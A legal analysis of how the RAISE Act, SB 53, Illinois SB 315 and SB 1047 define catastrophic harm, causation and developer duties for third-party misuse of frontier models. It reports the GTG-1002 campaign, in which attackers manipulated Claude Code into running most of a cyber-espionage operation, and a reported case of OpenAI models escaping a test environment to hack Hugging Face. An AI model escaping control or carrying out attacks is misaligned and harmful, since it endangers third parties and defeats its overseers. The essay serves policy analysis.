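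"Probable consequence" therefore looks stricter than general foreseeability, though it need not mean "more likely than not". A court might have read it to cover misuse likely enough that a sensible developer would have planned for it. That reading would have been close to the California court's requirement of a particular hazard in *Kane*. The Future of Privacy Forum also treated New York's conditions, taken together, as narrower than the standard in SB 53.

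The preventability condition made the developer's carelessness part of the definition, since it overlapped heavily with breach of duty and factual cause in a negligence suit. The term "alternative design" comes from product liability law, in which plaintiffs often try to prove that a product was defective by pointing to a safer way of making it. The Future of Privacy Forum reverses this condition, describing it as a requirement that nobody could reasonably have prevented the harm, which would have made developers responsible only for attacks they could not reasonably have prevented.

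This condition was loosely drafted. Grammatically, the developer had to be able to prevent or mitigate the attacker's conduct, not the resulting harm. An early warning that let the police evacuate a building might save 100 lives without changing what the attacker did. A court would probably have counted such a warning as mitigation, since people usually speak of mitigating harm rather than conduct, but the developer could have argued otherwise.

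Open-weight models raised a more serious problem. A developer might have shown that no design or security measure would have stopped a skilled user from restoring a model's dangerous abilities, and that only keeping the weights private would have. If keeping them private was not a "safety protocol", the harm would have fallen outside the definition, and the developer would have been better off because its model could not be made safe. A court could have avoided this result by treating the decision whether to publish the weights as part of the developer's protocol, which the act defined broadly enough to include any documented procedure for reducing the risk.

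### Applying the test to three attacks

The biological attack that killed 120 people in the opening hypothetical would have easily met the March 2025 test. It would also have met the substantial-factor condition, because the man had already tried and failed without the model. If the developer hosted the model, it had several ways to stop him, so the attack would probably have met the preventability condition unless he had got past safeguards that were as good as anyone could reasonably expect. The developer's best argument would have been that the attack was not a probable consequence of releasing the model. Internal tests showing that the model could guide an amateur through such an attack would have weakened that argument considerably.

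Proving all three conditions would only have established that the deaths were a critical harm. The state would still have had to show that the developer had broken a duty, for example by releasing the model despite an unreasonable risk. The families would have received nothing under the act. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no provision for compensation when he read the bill for *RTFB the RAISE Act*, and he presumed that after a real catastrophe a developer would have bigger problems than the fines.

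In a second case, a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, removes its refusals and uses it to develop a chemical weapon that kills 300 people. The act defined "person" as only individuals and non-governmental groups, but the rule referred to a "human actor", and the state's agents are human. If a court had ruled that a government was not a human actor, the three conditions would not have applied and the developer would have been worse off.

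Storing the weights was one of the developer's covered activities, so the theft would not have taken the case outside the definition. But the state would have had difficulty with the first condition if the foreign government had its own weapons scientists and would have succeeded without the model. The attempt to steal the weights was certainly foreseeable, since the act required protocols to address misuse by "sophisticated actors". But the attorney general might also have had to show that the killing was a probable consequence of poor storage, and many governments that steal technology do not use it to kill people. The third condition would have depended on the developer's security. The developer could reasonably have prevented a theft from a poorly protected server, but probably not one in which spies used a previously unknown flaw to defeat first-rate defences.

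Under the March 2025 test, the deaths counted as critical harm if the stolen model made the attack substantially easier, however well the developer had guarded it. The B print was more lenient toward careful developers, but it left a gap because its main duties applied before a developer deployed a model, and "deploy" did not include training or testing. A new company whose weights were stolen during its first training run might therefore not have broken any security duty.

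In a third case, an attacker already has complete instructions for making a weapon, but they are in a language he cannot read, and he uses a model only to translate them. He could have used another translation program or paid a translator, so the model would not have made the attack substantially easier or been a substantial factor in the deaths. That is enough to exclude the case under the B print, even though a developer might reasonably have screened technical documents about nerve agents before translating them. The case might not be excluded if the language was so rare that no other program could translate it and every human translator would have called the police.

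### A rule about past harm inside a ban on future risk

The three conditions described an attack that had already happened. A court had to decide whether the attacker's conduct "was" foreseeable and whether someone "could have" prevented it. But the act's main duties applied before release, when there would be no attacker's conduct to examine. A developer had to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. To enforce the deployment ban before an attack, the attorney general would have had to prove an unreasonable risk of a future attack that would meet all three conditions.

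Mowshowitz pointed out that the state could act against inadequate precautions before anyone was hurt. He also read the causal conditions as meaning, roughly, that a developer who met them had made a serious mistake. Both points are reasonable, but these two parts of the act do not fit together well.

If "probable" had its everyday meaning, the ban would have applied to weapons misuse only when misuse was likely. A 2 percent chance of a biological attack would not have counted as a risk of critical harm, however unreasonable it was to take that chance. A court would have had a strong reason to read "probable" more loosely, since legislators presumably did not mean to let a developer take such a chance.

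The preventability condition could also have made the ban on release inapplicable where it would be most useful. Suppose a developer has adopted every reasonable safeguard, but its tests show that the model can still guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. If no further measure could reasonably prevent the misuse, the resulting deaths would not have counted as critical harm, so the ban would not have applied. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release, but New York's attorney general could have reached the same result only by arguing that withholding the model was itself a safety protocol.

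The rule also complicated reporting. A developer had 72 hours to report a known critical harm, which left little time to decide whether an attack was a probable consequence of its own activities. It would often have had to report anyway, because theft of the weights or unauthorised use of the model was also reportable if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk.

Legislators could have avoided most of these problems if they had defined critical harm by scale and type and put the three conditions in the penalty section, where the conditions would have applied only after an attack. SB 1047 separated the definition from the penalty conditions in this way, requiring a stricter causal link for penalties than for duties.

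### Why legislators tightened the test

No stated reason for the stricter test is known. The closest is an industry complaint in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter from eight organisations, including the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, and one individual. The signatories opposed fines based on computing costs, a provision that appeared only in the March print. They also objected that developers would be responsible for third-party misuse, even through applications that others had built on their models. They argued that a developer could not foresee every misuse, "let alone control" it, and compared the bill to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident.

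The letter exaggerated, because the March print already excluded harm that the developer had not made substantially easier or more likely. But the signatories were right that the test did not require foreseeability or any ability to prevent the harm. The B print added both requirements, which suggests that the sponsors were responding to such objections, though the letter did not mention the test or propose new wording. Mowshowitz reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also circulated a memo against the bill before the vote and reportedly called legislators.

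Other changes to the bill are easier to explain. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* links the removal of the audit requirement to concerns about its cost and effectiveness, and reports Bores's explanation for removing the whistleblower protections. In a June interview with the radio programme Capitol Pressroom (*Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025)), Bores also described how amendments had curtailed the bill, although the programme's short written summary does not mention intervening actors.

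According to Mowshowitz's figures, the bill passed the Senate by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22, so the tighter test does not seem to have been a concession made to win a close vote. The late amendments may have helped produce these margins, but the votes do not show which amendments mattered.

### How the rule and the ban disappeared

The bill reached Hochul on 9 December 2025. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations over amendments with a text almost identical to California's SB 53. The sponsors at first rejected such a large change, and the two sides appeared deadlocked. Legislative leaders then won several additions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of California's 15 days, a requirement that developers describe their safety measures "in detail",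 and a new state office to oversee developers, but they failed to keep the ban on releasing unsafe models.

Hochul signed the B print on 19 December, with an approval memorandum that BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists as number 76. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She wrote that the agreed changes would require developers to publish frameworks with standardised criteria and to report incidents within 72 hours. The quoted passage does not mention intervening actors or the ban on deployment. Her complaint about vagueness could apply to "unreasonable risk", but she did not make that connection there.

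The simplest explanation for the rule's removal is that it was part of the definition of "critical harm". The amendment, published by the New York State Senate as S 8828, repealed the whole article and replaced that term with "catastrophic risk" from California's SB 53, so the rule could have disappeared without anyone objecting to it in particular. There was also a general argument for copying California. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the change because it would reduce the "patchwork" of state policies for companies that operate across the country. Berman and Oberfield attribute the governor's approach to aggressive lobbying by technology companies and other interested parties.

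The amended act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to large-scale harm. A developer can assess that risk before release, which avoids the B print's confusion about time. A future attacker's conduct no longer has to be a probable consequence of the developer's activities, and the state does not have to show that better safeguards would have prevented the harm. In these respects the amended act covers more misuse than the B print did.

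But developers have weaker duties regarding that risk. The amended act states in its legislative findings that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but none of its operative sections requires this. City & State New York describes the replacement for the ban as a duty to provide a warning in the safety plan, but the act requires somewhat more. A large developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, publish summaries of the assessments, and comply with its own framework. A company that promised in its framework never to release a model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent could owe a penalty for releasing one. Without that promise, it could release the same model as long as it followed its framework and described the risk honestly.

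## Which kinds of misuse do SB 53 and the laws modelled on it cover?

California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share one definition of catastrophic risk. It covers using a frontier model to make a biological weapon, but leaves out most other crimes people commit with a model's help, including cyberattacks in which the attacker closely supervises the model.

### The parts of the definition

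The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to large-scale harm. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human supervision; or evades the control of its developer or user.

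The act does not give a probability at which a risk becomes material. A 2 percent chance of an attack that kills 120 people would almost certainly be material, though it might have failed New York's earlier "probable consequence" test. A one-in-a-billion chance of the same attack probably would not be material. Between those probabilities, large developers set their own thresholds and publish how they set them.

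The four activities cover every route to misuse. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to someone else for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so deployment includes both hosting the model and publishing its weights. "Storage" covers misuse that follows the theft of a model.

The misuse must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries presumably count together, so an attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 25 would qualify. Property includes intangible property such as data, but a fall in a company's share price does not count. An attack that destroyed $300 million of data and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion would therefore fall well short of the threshold.

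The single-incident requirement matters because a popular model may help with many small crimes. If 20 unrelated poisoners each killed five people with its help, 100 people would be dead, but no single incident would be large enough to count. A harder case is an automated fraud that takes $2,000 from each of a million people. The act doesn't define "incident", so the developer could call this a million small incidents. The state would call it one $2 billion incident, which seems the better argument if one person set up the whole scheme.

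### Weapons, other crimes and human oversight

The weapons category does not mention human oversight. The man in the opening hypothetical chose his target, did the laboratory work and released the weapon himself, but the model gave him expert-level assistance, and 120 people died. The category applies whether he was a paying customer, had jailbroken the model or had bought stolen weights.

If someone used a model's advice to build a truck bomb and killed 80 people, the attack would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not conventional explosives. It also covers murder that a model commits on its own, but in this case a person would have driven the truck and set off the bomb. If a company found in testing that its model gives excellent advice on truck bombs, SB 53 would not require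 it to assess or disclose that risk.

The second category applies when a model engages in conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct must be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Arson is not on the list, so this category would not cover a case where someone ordered a fleet of AI-controlled drones to burn down $2 billion of empty factories and left them unsupervised.

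The condition about human oversight applies to cyberattacks as well as to the listed crimes. If a hacker directs each step himself, the attack is therefore probably outside the definition, as it is under New York's original act, even if he breaks into a water company's computers and poisons 200 people. SB 1047 avoided this result by listing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure separately from crimes that a model commits largely by itself.

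California's attorney general could argue that a criminal's supervision of a model should not count, because "oversight" suggests someone trying to keep the model within the law. This reading has some support: the legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers of "malicious uses and malfunctions", and courts must construe the act liberally. A developer would answer that a criminal is still a human, and that hackers never supervise a model to keep it lawful, so under the attorney general's reading the condition would exclude almost no AI-assisted hacks. The developer's reading fits the act's wording better.

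### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

It can be hard to decide whether supervision was meaningful, as a real case shows. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

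Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. People chose the targets and approved the move from investigating a target to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final selection of data to take. In a shorter account, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one stage, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

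Anthropic's full report refers to "minimal human oversight" in one place and to humans in "strategic supervisory roles" in another. The test in SB 53 is whether supervision was meaningful, and brief supervision can be. A bank manager may need two minutes to approve a loan that a clerk spent all day preparing, but the approval still decides whether the bank lends the money. GTG-1002's operators could have stopped each campaign before the break-in and again before the theft of data. They also had good reason to read what they approved, because the model sometimes invented credentials or exaggerated its findings. A court would probably find that they had supervised the model meaningfully, which would put a campaign run this way outside the second category.

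The attorney general's best reply would be that the relevant "conduct" is the hours of work that followed each approval, rather than the whole campaign. During those hours the model explored networks and analysed stolen data without guidance. At its peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody could have followed this as it happened, so no human oversaw that conduct. However, every attack by an AI agent includes some work that nobody watches, so the condition would again exclude very little. The argument would be stronger if the operators had approved everything without reading it, but a developer can usually see only the approvals, not how much thought went into them.

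The campaign would not have been a catastrophe under SB 53 in any case. Anthropic did not report any deaths or a billion-dollar loss, and copying data probably does not cause "loss of" property, because the owner still has the original. SB 53 was also not yet law at the time of the attacks.

But catastrophic risk covers future incidents. A developer that has watched a model carry out most of a cyberattack can hardly claim that a fully autonomous one is unforeseeable. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the model's fabrications were still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without a human directing them. Large developers therefore need to plan for autonomous cyberattacks, but the definition does not require them to plan for a model that lets a skilled and attentive hacker work ten times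 as fast.

### Stolen weights and a crime that kills ten

The same three categories apply when a thief misuses stolen weights. If he uses the model to make a chemical weapon that kills 300 people, the developer's storage of the weights may have materially contributed to the deaths. If he directs a cyberattack himself and uses the model to help, the attack is probably outside the definition. The third category, a model evading control, is unlikely to apply because the thief, not the model, evaded the developer's control, and the model follows his instructions.

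SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A single injury would be enough, but without one, a developer would not have to report the theft under this provision even if a foreign intelligence service had taken its most capable model. New York's original RAISE Act did not make reporting a theft depend on an injury.

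The narrow wording seems to date from the end of the legislative process. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) lists among the late amendments a change that limited some types of incident to those that actually result in harm. The whistleblower part of SB 53 has its own, slightly wider definition, which also counts a theft of weights that leads to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees the act protects but does not widen the developer's duty to report.

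Suppose a customer uses a hosted model to make a chemical weapon and kills ten people on a train. The act requires developers to report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The attorney general could argue that a risk of mass killing had partly materialised, but the more natural reading is that a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are more than 50. The developer would therefore probably not have to report the attack, although it would have to report the same ten deaths if the killer had used stolen weights.

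The developer's duties before an attack do not depend on how many people it kills. A model that can help someone kill ten people with a chemical weapon could probably help them kill 60, so a large developer should have assessed that risk in advance. If the developer promised in its framework to block such requests and did not, the attorney general could seek a penalty even though the attack was too small to report.

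There is a similar gap before an attack. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But a customer's plan to release nerve gas is not a critical safety incident, because no harm has yet resulted from it. A developer that finds the plan in its records therefore has no duty under this provision to warn anyone, even if it expects the attack within days. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, and other laws might require it.

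### What developers have to do

Some duties apply to every frontier developer. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. For example, a company whose tests showed that its model often helped with requests about nerve agents could not announce that the model always refuses such requests.

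Large frontier developers (those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year) must also follow a published framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments, as under New York's amended act. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company decides whether a capability could be catastrophic, what it does about such capabilities and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

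The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against theft by insiders or outsiders. The developer must provide the security it describes, but the act sets no minimum level, so even mediocre security can comply. This requirement no longer applies to weights once the developer has published them.

A large developer can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Suppose a company's framework says that it will not release a model that can guide an amateur through making a chemical weapon. The company deletes that promise on 1 March, releases such a model on 2 March, and publishes the new framework and its reasons on 31 March. The company would argue that it had met the deadline, and the attorney general would argue that it had to comply with the framework on its website, which still contained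 the promise on the day of release. The attorney general's argument seems better, because the act requires the developer to publish and comply with the same document. Even on that reading, the company would only have had to update its website before releasing the model.

### Penalties for breach, whatever the harm

California and Illinois penalise large developers for the same breaches as New York's amended act, and Illinois also penalises them for failing to have an audit. None of these grounds mentions what a third party did with the model.

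| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it has occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it has occurred |
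| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court would probably impose more for a broken promise that led to an attack than for a late document, but the maximum is the same for both. If a single violation in California allowed the man to kill 120 people, the developer would owe at most $1 million, or about $8,300 per death. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A late amendment cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

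The maximum penalty could depend heavily on how courts count violations, which the laws don't specify. Suppose a developer promises to screen every conversation for weapons questions, then turns off the screening for 90 days. If this is one violation, the maximum is $1 million in each state. If each day is a separate violation, it is $90 million in California and $268 million in either New York or Illinois. To argue against daily counting, the developer could point out that New York and Illinois expressly set a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a separate ownership disclosure. This suggests that legislators would have written a daily penalty here too if they had wanted one.

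These penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer, such as a start-up with $40 million in revenue, must report a theft of its weights that leads to a death, but does not face these penalties if it fails to do so. This seems a strange omission, since a new company may have both a very capable model and weak security.

### What Illinois adds

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, covers the same critical safety incidents as California's act but sets a stricter reporting deadline. In California, a developer has 15 days from when it "discovers" an incident. California's act doesn't define that word, so Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* advises company lawyers to define it themselves. In Illinois, a developer has 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred,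 so it cannot wait for a complete investigation. It must report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The main addition is the audit. According to Dougherty (2026), no other state had required one. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its pay must not depend on the results. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

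An audit could reveal that a developer had stopped screening for weapons questions after promising to do so. It would be less useful against a weak promise, because the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses its internal controls, not whether the model is safe to release. The audit also covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every required incident.

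### Enforcement up to December 2026

No penalty action under SB 53 was publicly known by December 2026. The number of incidents developers have reported is harder to determine, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must publish anonymised annual summaries beginning in January 2027. When Mondaq described the system in early 2026, the office had provided contact details for reports but had not yet released its official reporting mechanism.

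The attack on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of SB 53, although it was not third-party misuse, because no outsider directed the models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the act did not cover the attack and that Senator Wiener considered this a mistake. The attack was the kind of unsupervised cyberattack that the second category describes, but it was too small to qualify. Loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

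California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI anyway. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026), he said developers have a moral and legal responsibility to ensure that their models do not "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks". Enabling an attack would include helping a human hacker, which SB 53 mostly does not address, so a legal responsibility to prevent that help would usually have to come from another law.

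Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, but none under SB 53. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

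Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation and orders requiring monitoring and secure test environments. He would need to prove 400 violations to reach the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53, so the orders may matter more than the money. If the suit succeeds, he could try the same claims against a developer whose customer had carried out a cyberattack, but he would have to address the customer's own responsibility for the attack.

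In August, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require monitoring models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. That would address attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but not misuse by customers after release.

Governor Newsom went further on 18 November. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that the state, rather than each company, set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and report more incidents, and the state could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. A shutdown order could stop a criminal from using a hosted model but would do little about copies of published or stolen weights. The published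 outline of these proposals does not mention changing the definition of catastrophic risk or its condition about human oversight.

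## How much must the model have added to the harm?

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute", although the phrase helps decide which risks the act covers. The text in AGORA does define much plainer terms, such as "deploy", "property" and "model weight". New York copied the definition of catastrophic risk into the amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, without defining the phrase. Illinois also copied the definition and left the phrase undefined. Anyone applying it must rely on ordinary English, the rest of the act, and courts' existing tests for causation.

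The phrase is part of the definition of a risk, so developers must estimate before any attack whether a model will materially contribute to large-scale harm by third parties. Large developers can publish the required summaries of these estimates in a system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and test results. If the man in the opening hypothetical kills 120 people, California's attorney general can seek a penalty against the developer for making a false statement or violating its own framework, without proving that the model materially contributed to the deaths.

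Both the risk and the model's contribution must be material. A 30 percent chance that a future attacker will use a model to correct the spelling in his manifesto is a large risk, but the model's contribution would be trivial, so this is not a catastrophic risk.

Developers apply the phrase to past events only when they decide whether an attack is a reportable incident. Suppose the man used two companies' models, a textbook and advice from a former colleague. Each company would have to judge how much its own answers helped, probably without seeing the other's records. A large developer that wrongly decided it had nothing to report could owe a penalty, and a court might then have to interpret the phrase.

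### The readings that remain open

Under the definition, the model does not have to be the only cause of an attack, and the developer does not have to intend the harm, but trivial help is not enough. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model must also give "expert-level assistance", so a model that only explains what a virus is would fall outside the definition.

A court could still read "materially" as "more than trivially" or as "importantly". The attorney general would prefer the lower standard and could cite SB 53's instruction that courts construe it liberally. A developer would point to the act's ban on "materially false" statements. A false statement is usually material if it could affect a reasonable person's decision, so the developer would argue that a material contribution is one that could affect whether the attack succeeds or how many people it kills.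 This reading is plausible, but it would still cover much of the help that worries legislators.

A developer might also argue that a contribution is material only if the harm would not have happened without it, but this reading fits the text less well. Someone who gives $2 million to a $10 million election campaign has contributed materially, even if the campaign could have raised the money elsewhere. Legislators could have written "cause" if they had wanted a but-for test.

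SB 1047 gives some further support for a lower standard. Its enrolled text uses "materially enable" for the main link to harm, but "materially contribute" in an exclusion about other software. Drafters who use two phrases in one clause usually mean two things. "Enable" suggests giving someone an ability they lacked, while "contribute" only suggests adding to what they had. Some readers in 2024 thought that a model that halved the cost of an attack probably would not have materially enabled it, because a determined terrorist would pay double, but that a model that cut the cost a hundredfold probably would have. Under SB 53, it would be easier to argue that halving the cost was a material contribution.

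| Phrase | Where it applies | When someone applies it | How much the model or conduct must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Materially enabled" | SB 1047 (vetoed); RAISE Act as passed in 2025 (replaced) | Before release and after harm | More than trivial help; sponsors of SB 1047 expected courts often to ask about but-for cause |
| "Materially contribute" | SB 53; amended RAISE Act; Illinois act | Before release; after harm for incident reports | More than trivial help; otherwise undefined |
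| "Substantial factor" | California negligence law; also a condition in the June 2025 New York text | After harm | More than a remote or trivial factor, and usually a but-for cause as well |
| But-for cause | Ordinary negligence law | After harm | The harm would probably not have happened without the careless conduct |

### Substantial factor and but-for cause

Judges interpreting "materially contribute" may look to California's test for factual cause. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It can be one of several causes, but it must be more than remote or trivial. A judge could apply this definition to SB 53 almost unchanged.

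California courts chose the term "substantial factor" partly to help plaintiffs. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a 12-year-old boy had drowned, and the jury found the defendants negligent but did not find their negligence to be a proximate cause of his death. The Supreme Court of California disapproved the older jury instruction on proximate cause because it could lead jurors to focus on whatever was closest to the harm in time or place. In a misuse case, the closest cause would nearly always be the attacker.

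A small contribution can be a substantial factor. The Judicial Council of California quotes *Bockrath*, under which even "a very minor force" qualifies if it causes harm, but an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" one does not. Suppose the man had mastered 199 of the 200 steps in making his weapon and the model taught him the last. If he could not have finished without that step, the developer could not avoid liability merely by pointing to the other 199. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court criticised defendants who had tried to use the word "substantial" to avoid liability for small but necessary contributions.

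But the instruction's optional last sentence says that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. In most cases, therefore, a plaintiff must also prove but-for cause. "Conduct" here means the defendant's fault, so the question may be whether the harm would have happened with a better-guarded model, rather than with no model.

An exception applies when two causes operate at the same time and each is enough to bring about the harm. If the man had followed complete instructions from two models at once, neither developer could escape liability by blaming the other. The exception would not obviously apply if he used one model but could have used its rival. The developer of the model he used could then argue that its missing safeguard made no difference, because he would have gotten the same help from the rival if the model had refused.

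The man's own part in the attack does not by itself rule out factual cause. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant whose conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm cannot avoid responsibility just because another person's conduct was also a substantial factor.

"Substantial" means different things in different states. In the Oregon case *Haas v. Estate of Carter*, the plaintiffs asked for a jury instruction describing a substantial factor as "an important factor and not one that is insignificant". The trial judge refused and told the jury to apply the but-for test. "Important" seems stricter than California's "more than a remote or trivial factor". Courts in California, New York and Illinois could likewise disagree about "materially", even when reading the same definition.

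California relaxes its rules on proof for asbestos victims, who often cannot tell which company's fibres made them ill. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims*, jurors can consider how much an exposure added to the victim's risk of cancer. This resembles SB 53's focus on contributions to risk. The same approach would help the families of people killed with a model's assistance, but the instruction is only for diseases caused by asbestos, so the families would have to persuade a court to create a similar rule for AI.

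### Information that is already public

SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude some harm involving public information, because a developer adds little if its model only repeats what anyone can find. They use different tests to decide what to exclude.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Public information is excluded if | It is "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" | It is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" |
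| Sources that do not count as public | Covered models and their derivatives | All foundation models |
| A model repeats an obscure paper word for word | Possibly covered, if only specialists could find or use the paper | Excluded |
| A model combines a dozen obscure papers into one clear plan | Covered, according to a sponsor | Probably covered |
| A small, free chatbot gives the same answer | Probably excluded | Covered, unless another public source also has it |
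| Harm done with other software is excluded if | The model did not materially add to the other software's power to do or enable the harm | The model did not materially contribute to the harm |

In 2024, people disagreed about whether SB 1047 covered harm from a model combining obscure public papers. Some supporters of the bill told critics that it exempted anything already public. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* partly supported this, saying that the bill covered only marginal risks and excluded weapon recipes that people could easily find with a search engine. But the August amendments had limited the exclusion to information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably access. Calvin explained that the exclusion did not apply if only people with highly specialised skills could access the information. If a model expertly synthesised obscure virology papers and someone used the result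 to make and release a weapon, that would be a critical harm.

Critics replied that this would punish a developer because its model explained things well. A biologist who posts excellent lectures online is not normally liable if a viewer uses them to make a weapon. Supporters answered that a model can give one person detailed help with each mistake, more as a private tutor would. They also pointed out that the test was what information an ordinary person could access, not what that person already knew.

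Calvin's reading seems right, although the wording is not conclusive, since an ordinary person can literally access the many virology papers that are free online. "By an ordinary person" would add little to "publicly accessible" if being able to open a web page were enough. The amendment makes more sense if the person also had to be able to find the relevant papers and put them together.

SB 53 dropped the reference to an ordinary person and instead excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. A dozen papers, each containing one piece of a method, are not substantially similar to a single plan that orders the pieces and resolves contradictions between them, so the act seems to cover the synthesis that Calvin described. But the change also narrows coverage, because a page that a model recites from a publicly accessible specialist journal is excluded even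 if no ordinary person would have found it.

Much useful help would fall between these examples. A plain-English summary of one paper has the same content as the paper in a different form, so a court could decide either way. The exclusion is less likely to cover an answer about why the man's own experiment failed, because no public source discusses that experiment, although a general troubleshooting guide might contain the same advice. The exclusion also removes only the risk from the public information itself, so if 90 of the model's 100 answers were in textbooks, the developer would still have to assess the other ten.

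The exclusion was a late addition to SB 53. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 analysis, lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The final wording protects developers less than it first appears to, because the public source must be "other than a foundation model".

### Why a rival model's answers do not count

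SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. The definition has no minimum size. Suppose Company A's model gives the man a missing step in his method, and Company B's free chatbot would have given him the same step. Company A cannot use the exclusion unless the step is also in a book, on a website or in some other source that is not a foundation model.

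Without this limit, two developers could each say that their own model was harmless because the other's gave the same answers. And once one company released a dangerous open-weight model, its answers would count as "public" for every other developer.

SB 1047 blocked this argument only for covered models, the very large ones that the bill regulated. A smaller model that could explain virology papers to a beginner would have counted as a public source. As small models improved, they could have made more technical knowledge accessible to ordinary people, which would have widened the exclusion. SB 53 prevents this because even an old or small general-purpose model is a foundation model.

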